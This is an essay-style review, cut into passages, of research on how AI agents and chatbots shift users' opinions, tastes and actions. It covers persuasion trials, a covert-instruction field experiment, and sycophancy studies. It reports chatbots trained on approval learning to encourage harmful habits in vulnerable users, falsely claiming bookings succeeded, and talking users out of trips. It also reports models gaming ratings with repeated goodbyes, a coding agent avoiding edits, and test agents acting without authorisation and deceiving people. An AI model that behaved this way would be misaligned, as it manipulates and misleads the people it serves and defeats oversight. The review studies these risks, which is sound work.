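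Simon and Altay also argue that people are vigilant, checking whether a claim fits what they know, whether the argument is good and whether the source is reliable. However, people may be less vigilant with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people regarded an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Deciding when to exercise is also much more like the questions a personal agent would handle than deciding how to vote is.

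Small effects can add up across a population, and Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. It is less clear that small effects add up within one person, since the 754 advertisements had little effect and weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no clear sign that the influence was growing.

Simon and Altay's own evidence contains a better reply. They cite research in which campaigns urging people to eat well or stop smoking did little compared with making healthy food cheaper or more convenient, or cigarettes more expensive. They take this as evidence that messages are weak. But an agent that does someone's shopping controls convenience, so it could change what she eats without changing what she believes about food. Simon and Altay also suggest that when partners' politics do converge, shared circumstances, such as having children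 or buying a home, explain it better than argument does. An agent that helps someone choose a job or a place to live affects those circumstances too.

The field experiments also tested extra messages on voters who had already heard many. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect where little other information is available. Someone choosing a care home for a parent may have no adviser except the agent.

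### Backlash from users

A company that steered its users forcefully would probably get caught. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate that a chatbot can persuade more people by raising a subject more often or arguing harder, but that doing either makes the effort easier to detect. Users found even their restrained chatbot slightly more biased than an unmodified one, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Simon and Altay expect that all but the subtlest attempts to steer users would provoke a public backlash and legal action.

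The threat to the company's business is less certain. Users of the covert chatbot didn't report trusting it less, and they sent about as many messages as other users. But the researchers paid them to use it, so this doesn't show that ordinary customers would have stayed.

Velez and colleagues also gave the chatbot users' opening messages again, this time instructing it to persuade openly. A model that predicts which answers people prefer rated the covert replies higher than the open ones. This supports the idea that users dislike obvious persuasion, but it suggests that a company training on users' approval would favour subtle persuasion.

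Backlash depends on users noticing the influence and minding it, and a biased hotel recommendation looks like any other. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that the underlying problem is the priorities of the companies that own AI platforms, and warns users that they don't control what information goes into the AI. If an agent makes someone fonder of what it provides, as Bob's system did, the company may gain a more loyal customer. Simon and Altay accept a version of this point, since they are unsure whether efforts to reduce sycophancy will overcome the commercial pressure to build engaging companions. The threat of backlash therefore protects people's political beliefs better than their tastes.

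### Freedom to choose and to leave

Many people want an agent that knows them well. In *AI Companion Piece*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies to a warning about agents that use personal information when they negotiate with life insurers. He asks whether an agent negotiating for him shouldn't know as much as possible about what he values. He makes the same point about career advice, which might be better if the agent knew his blood test results and how he got on with his boss. A human adviser would consider such things.

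This argument applies to wants and values as well as beliefs. Someone may choose an agent because she hopes it will make her more patient or less fond of gambling. If she can see what it remembers, change its instructions and cancel it whenever she likes, some people would say she has consented to its influence. Competition should also help, because a user who dislikes one agent can try another.

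Velez and colleagues showed one way to make switching chatbots easier. They asked people who used an AI model to have it write a handoff document that gave the new chatbot their instructions and preferences. Users can therefore take at least some of their history with them.

But companies have good reasons to make leaving harder. An article in the online magazine Persuasion describes a "fierce but quiet competition" among AI developers to capture the context of users' lives, including their concerns and ambitions. A handoff document also contains the old agent's account of its user, so if Joel switched, the new agent might receive "does not enjoy swimming" with no sign that it began as a guess. He could avoid the mistake by starting without a history, but then he would have to explain his knee, his budget and his Saturdays again.

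Being able to leave also protects people only if they want to leave, and someone whose tastes have shifted towards what her agent provides will see less reason to do so.

### Influence as an ordinary part of life

People change one another's preferences constantly, and often for the better, as when a friend talks someone into taking up running. Simon and Altay add that democracies depend on mass persuasion to settle disputes without force. Anyone who objects to AI influence therefore has to explain what is wrong with it beyond the fact that it changes people's preferences.

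In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) compares persuasion to market making in finance. A market maker buys shares from people who want to sell now, sells them later to people who want to buy, and keeps the difference in price. Everyone involved can gain. Binder thinks most persuasion works similarly, with the persuader finding an action that would benefit both sides and presenting true evidence that the other person would gain from it. AI could become superhumanly good at finding such actions, so it could be extremely persuasive without deceiving anyone.

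A deal can benefit both sides and still be a poor one for the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bicycle would be worth £100 more to Joel than it costs and would earn his agent's developer £5. A second would be worth only £10 more than it costs but would earn the developer £60. Either purchase would leave Joel better off, so an agent could honestly recommend either. An agent serving the developer's interests would recommend the second and never mention the first.

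Binder's argument also depends on some measure of the person's interests. These are fairly easy to judge in a deal over a bicycle, but harder to judge when an influence changes what the person cares about, because he may approve of the deal only after it has changed him. Teaching can raise the same problem, but a student usually has several teachers and eventually leaves school.

Friendship also differs from an agent's influence because friends change each other, whereas Tomaino's participants saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argue that generative AI brings new risks of persuasion because it can respond to people and interact with them over long periods. The argument from ordinary life is right that influence on beliefs or values is not harmful in itself, but it gives no reason to think that an agent's influence will resemble a good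 friend's.

### The pace of institutions and habits

Even very capable AI may change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and people deciding to use those products. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, as those of electricity did, because people and organisations need time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

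Those figures are more than two years old, but the general argument doesn't depend on AI remaining weak. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. In a separate note on automating AI research, Narayanan calls the need for human involvement "a good thing" because it gives people points at which to oversee the process. If the same is true of personal agents, then families, schools and workplaces would have time to notice unwelcome changes and respond.

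*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the comparison with electricity and argues that AI is more like social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. This seems the better comparison for personal agents, because a household can hand over its shopping to one in an evening, while a hospital needs approvals, training and new procedures before it can change how it treats patients.

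Institutions that change slowly can also be slow to protect people. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a widening gap between what AI systems can do and the ability of institutions to govern or even understand them. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat slowness as enough protection either. They say institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform, and they regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Habits, too, may delay someone's first use of an agent, but they make it harder to stop once she has relied on it for a year.

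## Whether training produces agents that manipulate people

Influence incentives could exist without affecting real systems. Researchers have tested for an effect with simulated readers, simulated chatbot users and, more recently, real customers. Models often learned to win approval in ways their developers didn't want, but very few of these studies tested whether the models learned to change what people value.

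### Learners that change their own users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran some of the early experiments on this question in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift means that a system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A news feed scored on how well it predicts clicks could cause such a shift by making its readers more predictable, as Russell argued, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

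A short horizon ought to prevent this. Krueger and colleagues checked this with a simple game. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and on its previous one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should therefore always defect. Cooperating means giving up some reward now to create a better situation later, as Bob's system did when it showed him conspiracy content he hated.

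Ordinary learners with a one-round horizon nearly always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Each learner's reward and horizon were the same as before, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher and so were more likely to be copied.

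Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news feed in which seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic. Selecting among 20 feeds for accuracy made their predictions improve faster, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. Selection had this effect only among feeds that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. The researchers designed the simulated readers to change, so the experiment is evidence that selection can exploit such changes, but it provides little evidence about how easily real readers change.

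As a remedy, they also tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the game but not in the news feed. Rotation would be an odd remedy for personal agents, since much of their appeal is that they stay with one person.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot to get a thumbs-up from its users, who were played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all their tests. The simulated users rated the chatbot's replies. Training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the process with new conversations.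 Each conversation lasted one or two exchanges.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Say the booking worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
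| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models learned it too, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

In the therapy and politics settings, the users already wanted or believed what the chatbot endorsed, so it flattered them more than it changed them. The advice setting is closer to Russell's argument. If a hesitant user tried the harmful action, the simulation gave that user a good experience, and the user rated the conversation more highly after that. The chatbot could therefore get higher ratings by changing what the user did. Similarly, after failing to book a flight, the chatbot sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. A user who lost interest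 in the trip had less reason to give a bad rating.

Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tried making only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, with backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when nothing in the conversation described them as gullible. Harmful replies were so rare overall that they were hard to detect. The trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

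One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement in therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

The other remedy, having a separate model discard harmful conversations before training, often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming to have booked tickets and instead learned to talk users out of their trips. That may be worse for users, who will eventually discover a missing ticket but may never find out why they lost interest in a trip.

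### What simulated users can show

Experiments with simulated users can show that a chatbot will learn a harmful tactic in training if some users reward it, but not how many real people would reward it, because the ratings come from a model that follows the researchers' instructions. Simulated users also don't exist outside the conversation, so researchers can't check a month later whether they still want what the chatbot encouraged.

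Williams and colleagues accept that their advice setting was unrealistic, but reply that only a small minority of real users would need to give such ratings. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught a model to mislead human judges into accepting wrong answers. That study supports the claim that training can teach deception, though only about facts and computer code rather than anything the judges valued.

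Later experiments have also relied on simulation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to be truthful. Anthropic tested whether its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could run an influence campaign. A version trained to help with any request scored in a range that the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

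### Training on real users' reactions

By 2025, Meta and OpenAI had both described training chatbots on real users' ratings of individual replies.

Users of Meta's chatbot can respond to a message with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get one. They added this prediction to the reward for two new versions of the chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested both on real users. The version whose reward gave more weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary chatbot, though still only about 1.3 per thousand replies, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

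That version also said goodbye too often. People tend to send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. Training reinforced the habit, and the share of such replies rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye again and again. This is a clear example of a model gaming its ratings, but it is unlikely to make anyone dependent on a chatbot, because the goodbyes cut conversations short.

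According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

Users' ratings contributed to this both in training and in the decision to release the update. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model and liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded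 well. Choosing a version because users approve of it is a form of the selection that Krueger and colleagues studied.

The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that training on user approval can push a widely used product towards sycophancy, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. The company noticed within days, but its tests before release had missed the problem, even though flattery this obvious should be the easiest kind to catch.

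Coding agents can have the same problem if users' reactions are part of their reward. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, trains its Composer agent partly on how users respond, and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers changed the reward after noticing that Composer was editing less and less. The paper argues that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people who are trying to finish a job complain when it isn't done. This argument is persuasive for code, where the user can see that the work is missing, but less so for an AI companion whose flattery the user enjoys.

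### Where sycophancy comes from

These cases might suggest that models are sycophantic mainly because people reward them for it. Recent studies of open models suggest that much of the sycophancy appears earlier in training. Between text prediction and training on people's preferences, developers also train a model on examples of good answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage. One test used requests for personal advice and similar messages, and measured how often the models validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise:

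| Model | Text prediction | Example answers | Preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase came from the example answers. Across this test and two others, preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than people's preferences do.

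This finding weakens the claim that models flatter people simply because people like flattery. It bears less on Carroll and colleagues' argument about influence incentives, because these models learned from collections of preferred and rejected answers, not from the reactions of their own users.

Different kinds of sycophancy may also have different causes. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that even models trained only to predict text moved towards an answer suggested in the question. They moved further if the suggestion came from a professor than if it came from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their own answers when a user merely objected, while every model with later training gave way more often. When the objections escalated to include arguments and citations, however, Yang and colleagues found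 that the text-prediction models abandoned correct answers more often than the final versions did. The results therefore seem to depend on how a user pushes back and how researchers measure the response.

Human ratings favour agreement only slightly overall. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), Meta researchers examined three large collections of ratings and found that people preferred the more agreeable answer by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. It also varied greatly with who gave the ratings. When a user had made an invalid moral claim, visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters recruited from five countries for a study of diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

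### Sycophancy in current models

Anthropic reports that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. But the newer model gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. An assistant that flatters people less can still misjudge when to encourage them.

Personalisation is a particular concern for agents with memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that called for some correction or resistance. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Adding conversations that revealed a personality also raised the rate, even when they came from a different person. Adding long analytical text lowered it slightly, so the increases were not caused by extra length. The experiment tested single replies, so it can't show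 whether the effect grows over months of use. OpenAI found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Efforts to make a model kinder can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training increased wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect when they rewarded a model for values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they had deliberately chosen as likely to encourage agreement. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the scoring played those values down.

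Scores from different tests are not a sound basis for ranking models, because the tests count different behaviors. The 74% to 87% that Yang and colleagues measured includes replies that merely avoided giving direct guidance, which is sometimes sensible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a failure only if the user's claim called for a correction or some other challenge.

### Agents that change as they adapt

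An agent that learns after release can also acquire unwanted behaviour from its own experience, which some researchers call misevolution. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers on self-updating agents and related systems. They conclude that information can be harmless when an agent saves it but become harmful when the agent applies it more widely or gives it more authority. They cite research in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe.

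The swimming note that Joel's agent saved is a mild example, because it began as a guess and then limited his options. As Chen and colleagues point out, success in one situation is evidence that an update was useful there, but it doesn't mean the agent may use it everywhere. Deleting the original note may not undo the change, since the agent may have built other rules on it. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether repairs reach those later rules, or on whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning. Much of the work they reviewed is about security, so it offers only indirect evidence about influence on users.

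Agents may also deceive people to complete a task, even when they are not rewarded for approval. *Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes a security test in which agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs and in some cases tried to deceive real people, though nobody had told them to. AISI found no resulting harm and stresses that the test conditions were unusually permissive. The agents were trying to solve a security challenge and had no apparent reason to change what those people valued.

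### Longer horizons and lasting change

Most of these experiments used horizons too short to teach a model to plan a lasting change in someone's values. Users gave Meta's chatbot hearts for single replies, and Composer usually receives users' reactions to a suggested edit within an hour.

Williams and colleagues tried training over horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They think this was because the training was unstable, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-horizon training improve. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the argument that longer horizons encourage manipulation.

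They also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and often seemed willing to deceive users for their own supposed good. This could be strategic, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning was also about the next reply and didn't include a plan to change the user over several months.

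Developers have reasons to lengthen the horizon. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Han and colleagues want to explore training on whether users come back. Both changes could discourage flattery that people later regret, much as a longer horizon can discourage clickbait. But they would also reward an assistant for changing users in ways that make them more satisfied, or more likely to return, weeks later.

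The evidence that models learn to seek approval is strong, since it comes from commercial products as well as simulations. None of these experiments found a model working over a long period to change a real person's values, but most could not have detected this. A randomised trial like the one suggested for cultural drift could test for it by comparing an assistant trained on several months of ratings with one trained on single replies.

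## How far AI moves people's opinions and actions

In large randomised experiments, AI persuaded people better than human experts did in short conversations set up for that purpose. But a chatbot that secretly tried to persuade people while they used it for other things had little effect on them. The difference matters for personal agents, which have few occasions to argue about politics but many to advise people about money, food and work.

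The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together dozens of studies from two years of research, with more than 80,000 participants. The report's main conclusion, according to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), is that a ten-minute text conversation with an AI can change people's opinions, get them to sign a real petition and get them to give away money. Kobi Hackenburg, of the institute and Oxford, led the studies of human experts, of what makes models persuasive, and of petitions.

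### AI against expert persuaders

The comparison with experts comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than that chat did.

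| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, partly against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

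The tournament began with 1,154 people, and roughly the best tenth went on to face the AI. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves and could win a £1,000 prize. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more in the same time. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

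This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the limit also left people with less to read and more time to think. But the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than either the number of words or the number of accurate claims did. People were bad at telling accurate claims from false ones, and the number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people thought that persuader had lied.

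Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is more than two a minute, too many for most people to check as they read. An AI that argues this way gives reasons, but so fast that it is hard to reject the bad ones.

A separate experiment compared an AI with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked to a canvasser or the AI, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. Only £1 was at stake, so these results may not carry over to people choosing a mortgage or a career.

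All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI might not be more persuasive than someone the person already knows and trusts. A personal agent could eventually have that kind of trust itself, since its user may have relied on it for a year.

### What makes a model more persuasive

A larger study, published in the journal Science in December 2025, looked for the causes of AI's persuasiveness. For Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Talking with a model moved opinions 41% to 52% further than reading a 200-word argument written by the same model. Several changes made the conversations more persuasive:

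| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Selecting the replies predicted to persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched an older version of the much larger GPT-4o. The gain was smaller for leading commercial models, possibly because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

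The method deliberately creates an influence incentive. The score measured only how far people's opinions moved, and nobody specified which arguments the chatbot should use. This shows that a developer with a record of users' reactions can make a model more influential without knowing in advance what will work.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the later GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the experiments.

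The false claims look more like a by-product than the cause of the persuasion. Instructing one model to make up information led to more false claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. A model pushed to make many claims may run out of true ones, but people are still persuaded partly by false information.

### Opinions and actions

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions, but people's opinions and actions often change independently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). They had 14,779 British adults talk to an AI about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate site and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

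In the first of two experiments, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which tested eight strategies, it raised the share by 19.7 points, from about 21% to about 40%, according to Faisal. People's opinions of the petitions changed much less.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was effective at changing opinions but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies added 23.7. The researchers found no correlation between a conversation's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate one.

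Much of the explanation is that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. If a woman who already wants Britain's trees protected signs when an AI asks her to, her signature is evidence that the AI influenced what she did, but her preferences haven't changed.

Many people want this sort of help from an agent. Joel wanted to exercise long before his agent found him a cycling group. But people have many preferences they never act on, and an agent that chose which ones to encourage could change the course of someone's life without changing any of those preferences.

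### How quickly the effects fade

In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In the study of human experts, researchers contacted people again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

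Some of the effect of one conversation therefore lasts, but most of it fades. To change people's views permanently, a company would have to keep returning to the subject, which a chatbot that people use every day could in principle do.

### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues tested that possibility in the summer of 2026. They built a chatbot with the usual features, including web search, file uploads and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks in which people got used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

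- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The instruction, under the heading "Private confidential goals", was for the chatbot to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against basic income as a natural continuation. The chatbot could do this only once per conversation and had to leave the subject alone if no opening arose.

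The researchers chose basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm views on the policy, and it fits easily into everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies might also plausibly want to influence opinion on it, since some in the industry have promoted it as a response to jobs lost to AI. In separate tests where participants had to discuss basic income, both models behind the chatbot had substantially changed people's views of it.

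Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Over the whole period, 60% of the people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction saw the subject mentioned at least once. Partway through, the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. They estimate that reaching this many people without those additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

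By the end, the group with the hidden instruction had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued for. The open conversation moved people 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would make the average man about 2 millimetres taller, and a shift of 0.36 about 2.5 centimetres taller. On the survey's five-point scale, the hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.05 points and the open conversation by 0.49.

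The researchers also treated one survey question as a referendum on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. They estimated that the hidden instruction would have changed it by 1 point, with a margin of error from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

### The effect on people who heard the argument

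The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning it compares everyone whose chatbot had the hidden instruction with everyone whose chatbot didn't, whether or not the chatbot ever mentioned basic income. Comparing only the people who heard the argument with everyone else would mix the argument's effect with existing differences between the groups, because people who talk to a chatbot about money may differ from people who ask it for recipes.

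The cost is that the result is diluted by the 40% who heard nothing. If the instruction had no effect at all on those people, the whole shift must have come from the other 60%, and the average effect on them was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

The chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side, so Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation. They counted people as exposed only if the chatbot argued that side in at least one of their conversations. The instruction raised the share of people exposed by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of about 0.068, with a margin of error from zero to 0.136.

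Both calculations assume that the instruction influenced opinions only through the conversations counted. If it also changed the chatbot's other answers about the economy, or if a weak mention had some effect, then 0.068 is too high. The stricter version also assumes that no one missed an argument because of the instruction, which seems safe here.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap, because even among the people it reached, the hidden argument had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. One likely reason is that the hidden argument was shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. The studies of persuasion suggest that quantity matters.

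Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but many people had heard the hidden argument days or weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect had faded to 40% of its original size, as the effects of conversations in the Science study did after a month, it would have been about 0.14, only about twice the estimate for people whom the hidden argument reached. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but they cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

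Some of their own data suggest the same thing. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. This evidence is weaker because people chose when to have those conversations.

Repeating the argument did not seem to make it more persuasive. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions heard the argument in 1.87 conversations on average, and the bottom third in 0.78, but the top third were no more persuaded. Even they heard it only about twice in eight weeks, and briefly, so this is weak evidence about an agent that could return to a subject every day.

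### Hidden persuasion on a subject people were asked to discuss

A smaller experiment, which Velez and colleagues ran during the first four weeks, helps to separate the effect of hiding a chatbot's instructions from the effect of people rarely raising the subject. They randomly assigned 4,423 people to a chatbot with hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, so nearly everyone had reason to raise the subject.

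This time the effect was 0.168 standard deviations, about five times that of the basic-income instruction. Three weeks later it was still 0.101. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks, and by the ninth week it had fallen to 0.03 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Once people are talking about a subject, a chatbot can therefore persuade them reasonably well without ever admitting that it is taking a side. The experiment was not fully comparable to the main one, because it compared a one-sided chatbot with a balanced one rather than with one given no instruction.

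On individual questions, the chatbot shifted people's beliefs about social media more than their views on policy. They became less convinced that too much social media harms young people and that scientists consider it harmful, but their support for banning children under 16 from social media hardly changed.

### What the field experiment leaves open

The eight-week experiment is the best available evidence about covert political persuasion in ordinary use, and it counts heavily against the fear that a company could quietly swing an election by editing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about personal agents, for several reasons.

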